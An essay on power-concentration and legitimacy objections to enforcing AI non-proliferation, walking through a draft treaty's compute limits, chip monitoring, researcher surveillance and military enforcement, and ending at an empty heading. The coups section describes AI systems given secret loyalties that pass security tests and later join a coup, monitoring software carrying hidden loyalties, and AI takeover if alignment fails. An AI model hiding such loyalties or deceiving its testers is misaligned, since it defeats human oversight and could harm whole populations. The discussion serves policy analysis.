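# Legitimacy and power-concentration objections to enforcing AI non-proliferation

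## Why a plan for safe AI may include stopping other projects

AI non-proliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear policy, means preventing any further actor from building AI that could cause a global catastrophe. Its advocates most fear superintelligence, AI that is substantially better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match humans at nearly all of those tasks, mostly because it could take over AI research and so bring superintelligence closer. A ban on such systems needs an enforcer to detect and stop forbidden projects. The enforcer could be a company, a state, an alliance or an international body. Critics object to the enforcer on grounds of power concentration and legitimacy. Power concentration means that a small group gains control over others who can no longer check or reverse it. Legitimacy is the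 right to make and enforce rules, which is distinct from the ability to do so and from wide acceptance.

### What one aligned AI leaves undone

Building one aligned AI, which reliably pursues what its developers or users intend and does not seek control for itself, does not make other laboratories' systems safe. Otto Barten, in *AI regulation may be more important than AI alignment*, calls this the evolutionary side of the problem. Unless safe systems prevent unsafe ones from being built, the danger remains, because someone will eventually build one. To show that harmlessness alone is not enough, Barten cites a jibe from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, that anyone who only wants an object that does nothing dangerous could try a sponge.

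The first developer might keep its lead for only a few years. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, starts from other researchers' estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped advancing, a rival with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and a rival with a hundredth in about four and a half. The halving time could be anywhere from five to fourteen months, and a pause would probably slow the trend, while automated research could speed it up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up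 in six months.

More aligned systems would not necessarily help, because an AI aligned to its owner does what its owner wants. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that once many groups hold AGI that can improve itself, whoever attacks first probably wins, and one vicious owner is enough to start a conflict.

A full success story therefore has at least three steps:

1. Somebody finds a technical solution to alignment.
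2. The leading developers adopt it, and adopt it properly.
3. Nobody elsewhere builds an unsafe system.

The middle step is harder than it looks because, according to *Alignment is not all you need*, the advantage of moving first could push developers to rush out systems without properly implementing a solution they already have. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes the same dilemma, in which a developer who moves too fast may cause the catastrophe, but one who moves too slowly may let somebody less careful cause it. Still, a national government could manage this step with familiar tools. Carlsmith imagines competing companies submitting a safety case to a regulator before each dangerous stage of development. The regulator decides whether they may proceed but builds no AI itself, much as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without making them.

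No such regulator exists beyond the border, so the enforcer has to find foreign or hidden projects, judge whether they are dangerous, and stop those that are.

The steps need not come in this order. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would begin with prevention, through a worldwide halt that could last decades while researchers work on alignment. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation, also has governments act early. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived. Barten notes that a regime able to deny dangerous AI to almost everyone could deny it to the leading laboratories too. The means of enforcement are therefore nearly the same whether or not anyone has solved alignment, which explains why such different plans share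 this step.

Writers in this field use "pivotal outcome" to mean that the danger from unsafe projects has ended, by whatever means. A single large action, usually by one AI project using its AI, might achieve this (a pivotal act), or many separate actions by different institutions might achieve it together (a pivotal process).

### The objection, premise by premise

The case against such an enforcer runs as follows.

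1. Prevention must cover everyone who could build the dangerous system.
2. Covering everyone takes far-reaching surveillance and force.
3. Whoever holds these powers can escape the control of others.
4. Nobody has authorised anyone to hold them.

If all four claims hold, a plan that ends in stopping other projects either fails or gives someone unchecked and unauthorised power. Almost no one in the debate accepts all four without objection.

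Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the demand that prevention cover everyone. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026) they recommend resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their best example is software security. Tools that find flaws at a scale no person could match have been free to download for years, and defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems, made these tools a core part of their defence. Non-proliferation depends on a single chokepoint, and they think it gains a few months at most. Most of their argument concerns people who misuse AI. It applies less easily to an AI that takes control itself, because resilience requires that someone is left to repair the damage. In their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they do address misalignment, and warn that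 drastic measures premised on uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

A commenter in the discussion of Barten's essay reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite assumption, that AI will be very powerful. The commenter argues that an aligned AI with a head start could build up industry, eventually in space, until no later rival could match its resources. It would stop engineered diseases with physical barriers and detection, and use its vast wealth to find software flaws first. Barten doubts that the public would tolerate such an expansion, and thinks an AI might be strong enough to seize the world without being strong enough to industrialise space. A developer with a permanent lead would also concentrate power, so avoiding the ban this way would keep much of what critics dislike about the enforcer.

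Scher and colleagues give the same answer to both versions of the hope that defence will keep up with attack. For some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, attack may stay cheap and defence infeasible. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the new tools before defenders have finished using them to strengthen their defences. This seems right, but it shows only that defence could fail in some cases. How often such failures would be catastrophic is a matter of judgement.

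It is mostly defenders of non-proliferation who dispute how much surveillance and force enforcement would need. Critics such as Kapoor and Narayanan agree that it would be intrusive. They expect it to grow from licences for new models to limits on openly published models and on what researchers may share, which is one reason they oppose starting. By contrast, Barten thinks that people would keep their democracies and freedom of expression, and that some industries and researchers would have to give up things they wanted to do.

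The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training an AI model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations) in total. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times that much. Developers would need approval for training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors and intelligence services would check compliance, with help from whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. The treaty would let existing chips survive, and Scher and colleagues concede that this might leave a short breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to build a forbidden system after deciding to break the rules. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them could extend it to a decade or more.

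The powers an enforcer needs depend largely on how long the restrictions have to last, so a three-year pause and a thirty-year halt would in effect need different enforcers. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> after five years, which is below even the limit for approval. The enforcer would have to keep lowering its limits, eventually towards what ordinary computers can do, or police the research that produces the gains. Scher and colleagues choose to restrict the research, and think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. Carlsmith believes that controlling chips alone might work for a few years, but he finds the surveillance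 needed for high confidence that no secret research is going on anywhere "extremely scary in itself".

Force might matter less than critics suppose if the parties mainly need reassurance. In an example from Carlsmith with invented figures, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to superintelligence alone, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. A country that trusts its rival to wait has good reason to wait too, since rushing would add 40 percentage points of risk. An enforcer would then mostly provide proof that others are waiting. Governments or companies that do not believe in the danger are the harder problem, because they would not accept such estimates.

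One objection is that whoever holds these powers could escape control. Another commenter on Barten's essay could not picture an institution able to prevent unauthorised AGI indefinitely but unable to stifle dissidents with the same tools. Defenders propose accountability, meaning arrangements that let others learn what an enforcer does, judge it, and correct or remove it. Carlsmith mentions independent oversight bodies, transparency and clauses that make powers expire, but he does not regard the matter as closed and names power concentration among his central worries about restraining AI. Scher and colleagues expect that, without an agreement, a private company would build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten individuals would control it. This is a serious point, but an enforcer could be less dangerous than that and still be able to escape its limits.

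Barten answers that a state could have the authority, and that only a state could legally stop other people from building AI. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues similarly in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He accepts that if other AGI projects keep running, one of them will probably cause human extinction, but he objects to the usual wording that the first successful group "allows" this. In his view, the world allows it and should deal with it. This answer is reasonable within one country but weaker across borders. The draft treaty's governing council would start with only the United States and China as members, and its signatories could act against countries that never signed.

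Some people accept all four premises and still want the enforcer. Critch reports meeting at least a dozen people who seriously held that AGI laboratories should shut down their competitors by force, because otherwise nobody would. Carlsmith does not go nearly that far, but he gives the reasoning behind that position, which is that if humanity can survive only by restraining AI, then ruling out restraint means planning on dying. On this view, the four premises describe the drawbacks of enforcement, and the dispute is over whether the danger is great enough to justify them.

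### Two complaints that come apart

The complaint about power concentration concerns the third premise and the complaint about legitimacy concerns the fourth, but people often conflate the two. Critch did something similar when he wrote of "legitimate" global regulation. A reader objected that the word fails to distinguish between something not working, having bad side effects, and lacking an agency's approval. Critch agreed and wrote of a broader base of consensual actors instead.

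If every parliament in the world ratified a treaty giving an agency the right to inspect and disable any data centre, the agency would have as good a mandate as anyone could ask for. Ten years later, its director could still start switching off the computers of newspapers that criticise the agency, with no government able to resist. That danger would exist from the first day. By contrast, a small company that broke into one reckless competitor's network and wiped a half-trained model would have no right to do so, but it would be no more powerful afterwards. The competitor would fix the vulnerability, and the same attack would not work again.

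Objections about legitimacy and objections about concentrated power need different remedies. Dividing an enforcer's powers among several bodies makes abuse harder, but it does not show that any of them has the right to act. A vote can give an enforcer a mandate, but the enforcer may later become impossible to remove.

### Three candidates for the role

One AI project might enforce non-proliferation itself. In Yudkowsky's toy example, an aligned superintelligence melts every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. Critch wrote in 2022 that the leading laboratories did not seem to approve of such plans. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first groups to control AGI will probably try something similar anyway, before the technology spreads.

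A state or an alliance could act on its own authority. Carlsmith's example is the "entente" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in 2024, in which a coalition of democracies would use inducements and threats to bring other nations into a global regime.

Alternatively, many institutions could share the work, with national regulators, companies, inspectors and treaty bodies each doing a part. *AI 2040* comes close to this. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the central part of the plan is a joint regulatory regime with China, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. Shared enforcement can be hard to distinguish from an alliance. The treaty by Scher and colleagues is open to every country, so its members would see it as shared enforcement, but a government that stayed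 outside would face two superpowers acting together.

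## What an enforcer would have to see and be able to stop

Any enforcer, whether a company, an alliance or a treaty body, would need much the same powers to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives an unusually exact idea of how much power enforcement takes, because it sets these powers out article by article, down to the number of hours a country has to open a suspicious site.

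### Finding and watching the chips

The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, inspectors from the United States and China would review the code and data and give written permission at the data centre, and developers could use only methods from an approved list. A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. No one can recall the ones already published, but an enforcer could still stop people from improving them much.

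Inspectors cannot enforce such limits unless they know where the chips are, so the draft allows no cluster larger than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. An H100 running at half its full speed in 8-bit arithmetic (a fast, low-precision format) does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. An unmonitored cluster of 16 could therefore cross the approval threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations in 7.3 days, but would need two years to train a new model of the forbidden size, 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

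Large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. At that scale governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory registration, interviews with technicians, sting operations and police investigations. The treaty text gives them 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest ones.

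The enforcer also has to know what the declared chips are doing, because the treaty would allow running an existing chatbot but not training a much better one. The draft provides for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and possibly switches that let the treaty's governing council disable chips remotely. If inspectors still cannot rule out forbidden work, the owner has to turn the chips off.

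### A limit that keeps shrinking

These limits become less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the same result takes 1/3<sup>*t*</sup> of the original computation after *t* years. At that rate, one chip can do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, when 3<sup>*t*</sup> = 16.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to train an equally capable model after 2.5 years of progress | Planned date for registering such clusters |
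|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 11 minutes | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 18 hours | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 7.5 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 47 days | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | 2 years | Never |

After five years the gain would be 243-fold, and the permitted cluster could finish in three days. A home computer one-hundredth as fast as that cluster would match the cluster's original performance after a little over four years.

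Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which would take nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another improvement of that size would have the same effect as suddenly raising the limit from 16 chips to more than 100.

Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor home computers and think doing so would be morally undesirable anyway, so they turn to research instead.

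### From machines to people

The draft treaty would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on faster AI chips and ways of making them. Nobody could fund, teach or publish any of this research that its technical body prohibits altogether. Work on medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and other narrow uses would stay legal.

An enforcer can find a large data centre by its heat and power lines, but ideas leave no such physical signs, so it also has to watch researchers. How many it has to watch depends on whom it includes. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft suggests interviewing people who have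 worked on restricted topics or closely related ones, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Watching a few thousand people at large companies may not be enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. That is half the size of the cluster that anyone may keep unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters worldwide.

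The paper lists 28 measures that might help, which vary widely in how much they intrude on people's lives. Rewards for whistleblowers are fairly mild, and the US securities regulator has paid out more than $2 billion under a similar scheme since 2010. Other measures include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure workplaces where phones are banned, reviews of papers before publication, and sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project. Scher also includes polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. The paper warns that bad actors could use such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that some of the measures may prove undesirable on closer inspection.

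The ban itself might stop much of the research, because most researchers want to obey the law and investors would leave. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, at 10% it would take 25 years instead of two and a half for one chip to match 16. Progress may not follow effort that closely, since a few people with the right idea could matter more than thousands without it. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so hidden researchers would need more chips to test theirs, which would make them easier to find.

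### Export controls, sanctions and strikes

Detecting a violation is useful only if the enforcer can stop it. As the mildest step in the draft, members would by default not sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the treaty. Member governments would punish their own researchers for violations. If a state persists, others can turn to sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft's last resort is "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

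Any member may take such action if it has credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the treaty, is building superintelligence or is about to. The draft treats unauthorised AI development beyond its training limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, so credible evidence of that development is enough. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the governing council reviews each action. A country can leave the treaty after 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip factories, and it remains a possible target afterwards.

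An enforcer on this model needs to be able to strike any country that might build the forbidden system. The threat might be enough to stop a small state, but striking the United States or China could mean a major war, and the draft treaty depends on both of them wanting it to work. The draft also gathers chips in known places, which makes them easier to hit and disable. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage.

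### How little time there might be

How quickly an enforcer must use force depends on the breakout time. If a violator needs ten years to build a chip industry, other countries can investigate, negotiate and try sanctions first. If the violator already has the chips, they may have only weeks to act.

The draft tries to fit a fair hearing into this interval. An accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then calls for an inspection, the country has 24 hours to open the site. The process could take about six days even if the council decides at once. In that time, at the speeds in the table, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete half of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run, which is a hundred times the legal limit. Nobody knows whether a model of that size would be dangerous, and the enforcer would have to decide before finding out.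 The draft allows members to skip the milder steps in an emergency, and a short breakout time could make every serious violation an emergency.

Scher and colleagues still prefer keeping the chips to scrapping them, because people could go on using existing AI. They expect monitoring to be good enough. Keeping the chips seems reasonable for users, but it means governments have to be ready to strike at short notice for as long as the treaty lasts.

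The time available to detect and stop a violation can also shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival countries, one of them six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it resumes after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. A monitoring system that takes ten months to detect a violation would be adequate at the start but too slow a year later.

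Monitoring has to intensify to make up for this. If inspectors would discover a violation at an average rate of *m* per month, they catch the violator within *w* months with probability 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of getting caught is enough to deter cheating. This takes about 0.03 discoveries a month at first and about twice that after two years. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and an enforcer who thinks that a single success could kill everyone would want much better odds. By the same formula, cutting the success rate to 5% takes nearly eight times as much monitoring as deterrence does.

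Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration. In the example, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, so the violation is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. The draft treaty would also let its council cap yearly chip production, which would slow the growth of computing power. Whatever the exact numbers, if computing power grows while the rules stay the same, the enforcer has less and less time to respond.

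### Whether lasting prevention means watching everyone

Some writers think that lasting prevention leads to something close to total surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, because other physicists would rediscover it, and they could not remove the materials. Threats of punishment would not stop the few people who want destruction at any price, and if even one person in a million destroyed a city, civilisation would not survive.

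The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting within their borders, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have a wide variety of motives. Changing everyone's motives looks hopeless, so that leaves much stronger policing and global governance. In an extreme illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send the police or a drone. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

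Bostrom does not recommend building such a system. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and deliberately says little about the drawbacks of surveillance. But he argues that waiting could be fatal, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days before the danger. Governments might therefore want to have one ready and use it sparingly, though Bostrom admits that this would make oppression more likely.

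Advanced AI currently resembles the real atomic bomb more than the imaginary easy one. Developers need thousands of specialised chips, just as bomb makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, and a government can control both. The bottom row of the table shows how AI could come to resemble the easy bomb. It would be worse in one respect, because someone who only hoped to get rich and misjudged the danger could cause a catastrophe without intending to.

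Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, applies the argument to AI. Based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, Barnett thinks it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Scher and colleagues later set their ban at this level, so if Barnett is right, their training limit would not be low enough by itself. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, the price of computing power equal to the 16 permitted chips would fall from $500,000 to between $15,000 and $50,000 in ten years, even without better algorithms.

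A country that broke the ban could become enormously rich. Barnett compares this with tax havens, which governments have failed to abolish even though countries gain much less from being one. Keeping the ban in place for more than a few decades would plausibly take a world government and a global police state, although Barnett calls this conclusion uncertain. The argument does not apply to a brief pause, which Barnett treats as a separate and more open question.

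Both arguments depend on the dangerous technology becoming cheap, and the draft treaty is designed to prevent that. If it froze algorithms and chip design, nobody would need to wear a tag. Barnett replies in effect that the freeze itself requires the police state. Better algorithms come largely from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping them means suppressing "what is ordinarily considered free speech". The finding that half of the innovations in two leading models took fewer than eight chips supports Barnett. But few people have the necessary skills, and they need to test ideas at scale, which supports Scher and colleagues.

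Closely monitoring tens of thousands of people could probably hold progress back for several years. Barnett's argument is stronger over decades, because an enforcer cannot take back an algorithm once it leaks, and each leak brings dangerous AI closer to being possible on ordinary computers.

For biology, Bostrom suggests milder options than the tag, such as having a few closely watched companies synthesise DNA for everyone, so that nobody else needs to own the machines. Similarly, the draft treaty lets owners whose chip clusters move to a monitored site keep using them remotely. Such arrangements protect privacy well as long as the dangerous activity still needs equipment that few people own.

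### What would make the task smaller or larger

An enforcer's biggest advantage is that so few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes one type of machine these factories need, and two or three companies dominate production of the special memory these chips use. An enforcer could track new chips from these few factories to the data centres without watching the public. However, China's own chip industry is growing, and the enforcer would have to track its chips too.

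For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They add that if chips are kept in few countries, fewer governments have to cooperate. But better methods of training across many sites let small data centres act together as a large one, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small ones.

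A short time limit would also reduce what the enforcer has to monitor. The ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is deliberately cautious, so algorithms may be able to improve somewhat before anyone can train a dangerous model below it. Suppose that danger begins at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with 2025 algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, such a model could be trained within the legal limit after a little over four years. A three-year pause might then need only chip controls, and the enforcer could leave researchers alone. The margin would disappear sooner if danger begins lower or if there is another advance as large as the transformer.

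Someone has to end the pause. Barnett points out that Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent exit. An AI pause might also become permanent if governments demanded proof that new systems were safe, because no one knows how to provide it. Scher and colleagues want an agreement without an end date, though they accept that even five years might reduce the risk substantially.

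The enforcer's task had probably grown by late 2026. If algorithms kept improving threefold in the year after the draft appeared, its 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips to have the same effect. There are also more chips, and Scher and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. In 2025 they estimated that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of the size that the draft leaves unmonitored.

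Trained models are harder still to contain, because anyone who has a model's files can copy them. Some developers publish theirs, and Scher doubts that companies could protect the others from a determined state. Containing models matters more as AI takes over AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no obvious sign that just running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, when any agreement came into force.

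A secret project would then need chips and a copied model, but hardly any human experts. Interviews and whistleblowers would catch less, and the enforcer would have to check what AI systems are working on. Scher proposes having software scan everything users type into AI models and everything the models write back. Scher notes that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than intensively monitoring people. That is true of an AI working alone in a laboratory, but scanning ordinary chatbot conversations also means monitoring the users.

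## How the power to enforce could become unchecked power

Critics doubt that an enforcer with all the powers described so far would keep using them only to stop dangerous AI. They fear that it would have AI its rivals lack, learn what those rivals are doing, decide who has broken the rules, and then extend the rules during an emergency that never officially ends. Checks such as competition, privacy laws, courts or elections normally interrupt each of these steps. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a fair place to look for weaknesses because it spells out how they tried to restrain the enforcer.

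### From inspecting to ruling

A country or company that leads in a technology usually loses its lead when others catch up. Non-proliferation deliberately removes this check, so it matters a lot whether the enforcer must obey its own ban. An AI project that used its superintelligence to stop everyone else would be exempt from the ban, which would also keep others from gaining the means to resist. The draft treaty is much better in this respect because the United States and China would have to follow the same training limits as everyone else. They would still start ahead, since most of the leading models are theirs and owners could keep running them. Military and intelligence data centres might also get less physical inspection, to protect their secrets. But as long as both countries have strong AI, each has some means of resisting the other.

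Enforcement would also give the United States and China unusual access to information about their competitors. The treaty's technical body would collect declarations, monitoring data and inspection results from data centres around the world, and would have to pass all of it unfiltered to both governments. Other members would not have this right, although the governing council could share sensitive information with governments of its choice. Scher and colleagues do want inspectors to report only what is relevant to the agreement, and they want monitoring methods that hide military secrets and users' data.

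No government has enough staff to read everything it could collect, which has long protected people from surveillance. AI would remove that protection. Amodei warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that a powerful AI could examine billions of conversations, detect pockets of disloyalty, and list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who never showed it openly.

Most legal systems keep the police from deciding who is guilty, but in the draft the same governing council approves short-notice inspections, rules on violations and reviews military strikes after the fact. All its members have to agree, and at first the only members are the United States and China. This restrains both countries, since neither could turn the council against a third country without the other's consent. But it also lets each block a ruling against itself. For example, a ruling that an American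 strike was unjustified would need an American vote. The draft's article on disputes does not provide for a court. A country that uses force does have to publish a statement, as soon as security permits, explaining what it attacked and when it will stop, so outsiders could at least debate the attack.

The rules can expand. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can immediately change the limits on training and chip cluster size, and which research is forbidden. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. Amendments to the treaty take effect as soon as the council's members agree. Other countries may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote.

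Governments normally limit the growth of an enforcement body's power by refusing to ratify a change or by leaving. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, they could not refuse a change, and a country would have to give up its large chip clusters before leaving. The draft keeps the number of decision-makers small so that the rules can keep up with better algorithms. But an honest tightening of the rules, such as extending them from data centres to researchers, would look much like a power grab to outsiders.

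Emergency powers often have an expiry date, or a legislature has to renew them. The draft treaty would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the halt, including a field of alignment research with years of proven success, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. World leaders might add others, such as a solution to unemployment or to power concentration. Someone would have to judge whether the world had met these conditions. Amendments need the agreement of the whole council, so either founding power could probably keep the halt going alone. Scher and colleagues see this unanimity requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules, but it would equally protect a government that wanted to keep its new powers. Voters outside the United States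 could not replace the council, although American voters could replace their own president.

### When orders need nobody to obey them

Even an enforcer that had escaped all these checks would need other people to abuse its power, such as engineers to switch off political opponents' computers, analysts to invent violations, and soldiers to fire on crowds. Some of them would refuse, leak their orders or carry them out badly, and a leader who expects this has a reason not to give such orders.

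Amodei thinks repression in present autocracies is limited because rulers need people to carry out their orders, and people are often unwilling to be as inhumane as their rulers want. He says AI would remove this limit. Swarms of millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. Chatbots that had known people for years could persuade them to be loyal. An AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could plan the whole campaign. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

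Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, work out how this could happen even in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- People who build AI could give it secret loyalties, so that a military robot passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup.
- A few officials or executives could have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking.

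Non-proliferation could easily produce exclusive access, because its purpose is to deny such AI to others. The other two dangers depend on how the enforcer does its work. Software that scans data without showing it to anyone would probably protect privacy better than human inspectors do, but a human analyst who notices that the search terms now include the names of opposition politicians can go to a newspaper. Software would report the change only if someone had designed it to, and the people who control it could remove that feature. Secret loyalties would be particularly dangerous in monitoring software, since every data centre in the world might have to run it.

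To prevent coups, *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several independent parties. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Most of these measures would suit an enforcer well, but sharing the most advanced systems would create more places from which a model could leak. The enforcer could partly avoid this problem by letting a parliament or an allied government use its AI without giving them the model's files. They could then check the enforcer's plans and evidence with an equally capable AI, though the enforcer could cut off their access.

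Amodei also ranks the groups that might misuse AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China combines strong AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second. They have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own people, but some of these safeguards are already eroding, and a government might bypass them because AI tools need so few operators. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres come third, and AI companies fourth.

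Amodei, who runs one of these companies, admits that this last item is awkward. The companies have the data centres, the models and the expertise, and some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to manipulate. They mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so most of the steps they would need to build an autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious. He wants close public scrutiny of the companies and their ties to government. He also suggests that they publicly commit not to stockpile military hardware, not to use their products for propaganda, and not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accounting for it.

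If an AI company enforced the ban, its mandate to stop dangerous projects would give it much of what Amodei thinks AI companies lack. It could lawfully enter its competitors' networks, and a state might lend it police or soldiers. This would look very suspicious today, but it would be a normal part of enforcing the ban.

### Would the race concentrate power even more?

In response to the charge of authoritarianism, Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse parts of their plan, in particular the centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. But they think the present course is far more dangerous. Whoever builds an aligned superintelligence may gain economic, military or technological power that no one can match. As things stand, the builder would probably be a private company, perhaps working with government agencies and with very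 little public oversight. Perhaps one to ten people would then have control, and there would be few ways to stop them from making their rule permanent. A halt would prevent anyone from gaining this power and give the world time to build institutions that could govern it.

They add that the powers in their plan are not as new as they sound. The US government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Where a government gains new powers, they expect shared international control, narrowly defined authority and transparency to reduce the risk of abuse.

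I find no flaw in the comparison between a halt and a race that somebody wins.

One reply to the power-concentration objection is that a handful of people with a superintelligence would have more power than a council with inspectors and a list of chips. But the race to build one leaves a few people in charge only if alignment succeeds. If it fails, the AI takes control or everyone dies. Supporters of a halt consider the race dangerous mainly because they think alignment will probably fail, and Scher and colleagues say that developers are not on track to solve it. The more pessimistic someone is about alignment, the less this reply can add to the case for a halt.

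The reply also barely addresses an enforcer that keeps advanced AI for itself. A project that used its superintelligence to shut down all others would leave the world's most powerful technology with a few people. Scher and colleagues warn about exactly this outcome, so their argument counts against that kind of enforcer. The argument could eventually count against their own plan too, because one of their suggested conditions for ending the halt is a globally monitored project to develop AI. Whoever controlled that project would have the power that the halt had kept from everyone.

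Several companies or countries might also reach similar levels of AI at about the same time and keep one another from dominating, an outcome between a halt and a single winner. Amodei takes this possibility seriously but does not find it reassuring. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so a small lead might grow until nobody can catch up. Even a stable balance could leave the world divided into autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government using AI against a population that has none.

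### Weighing abuse against catastrophe

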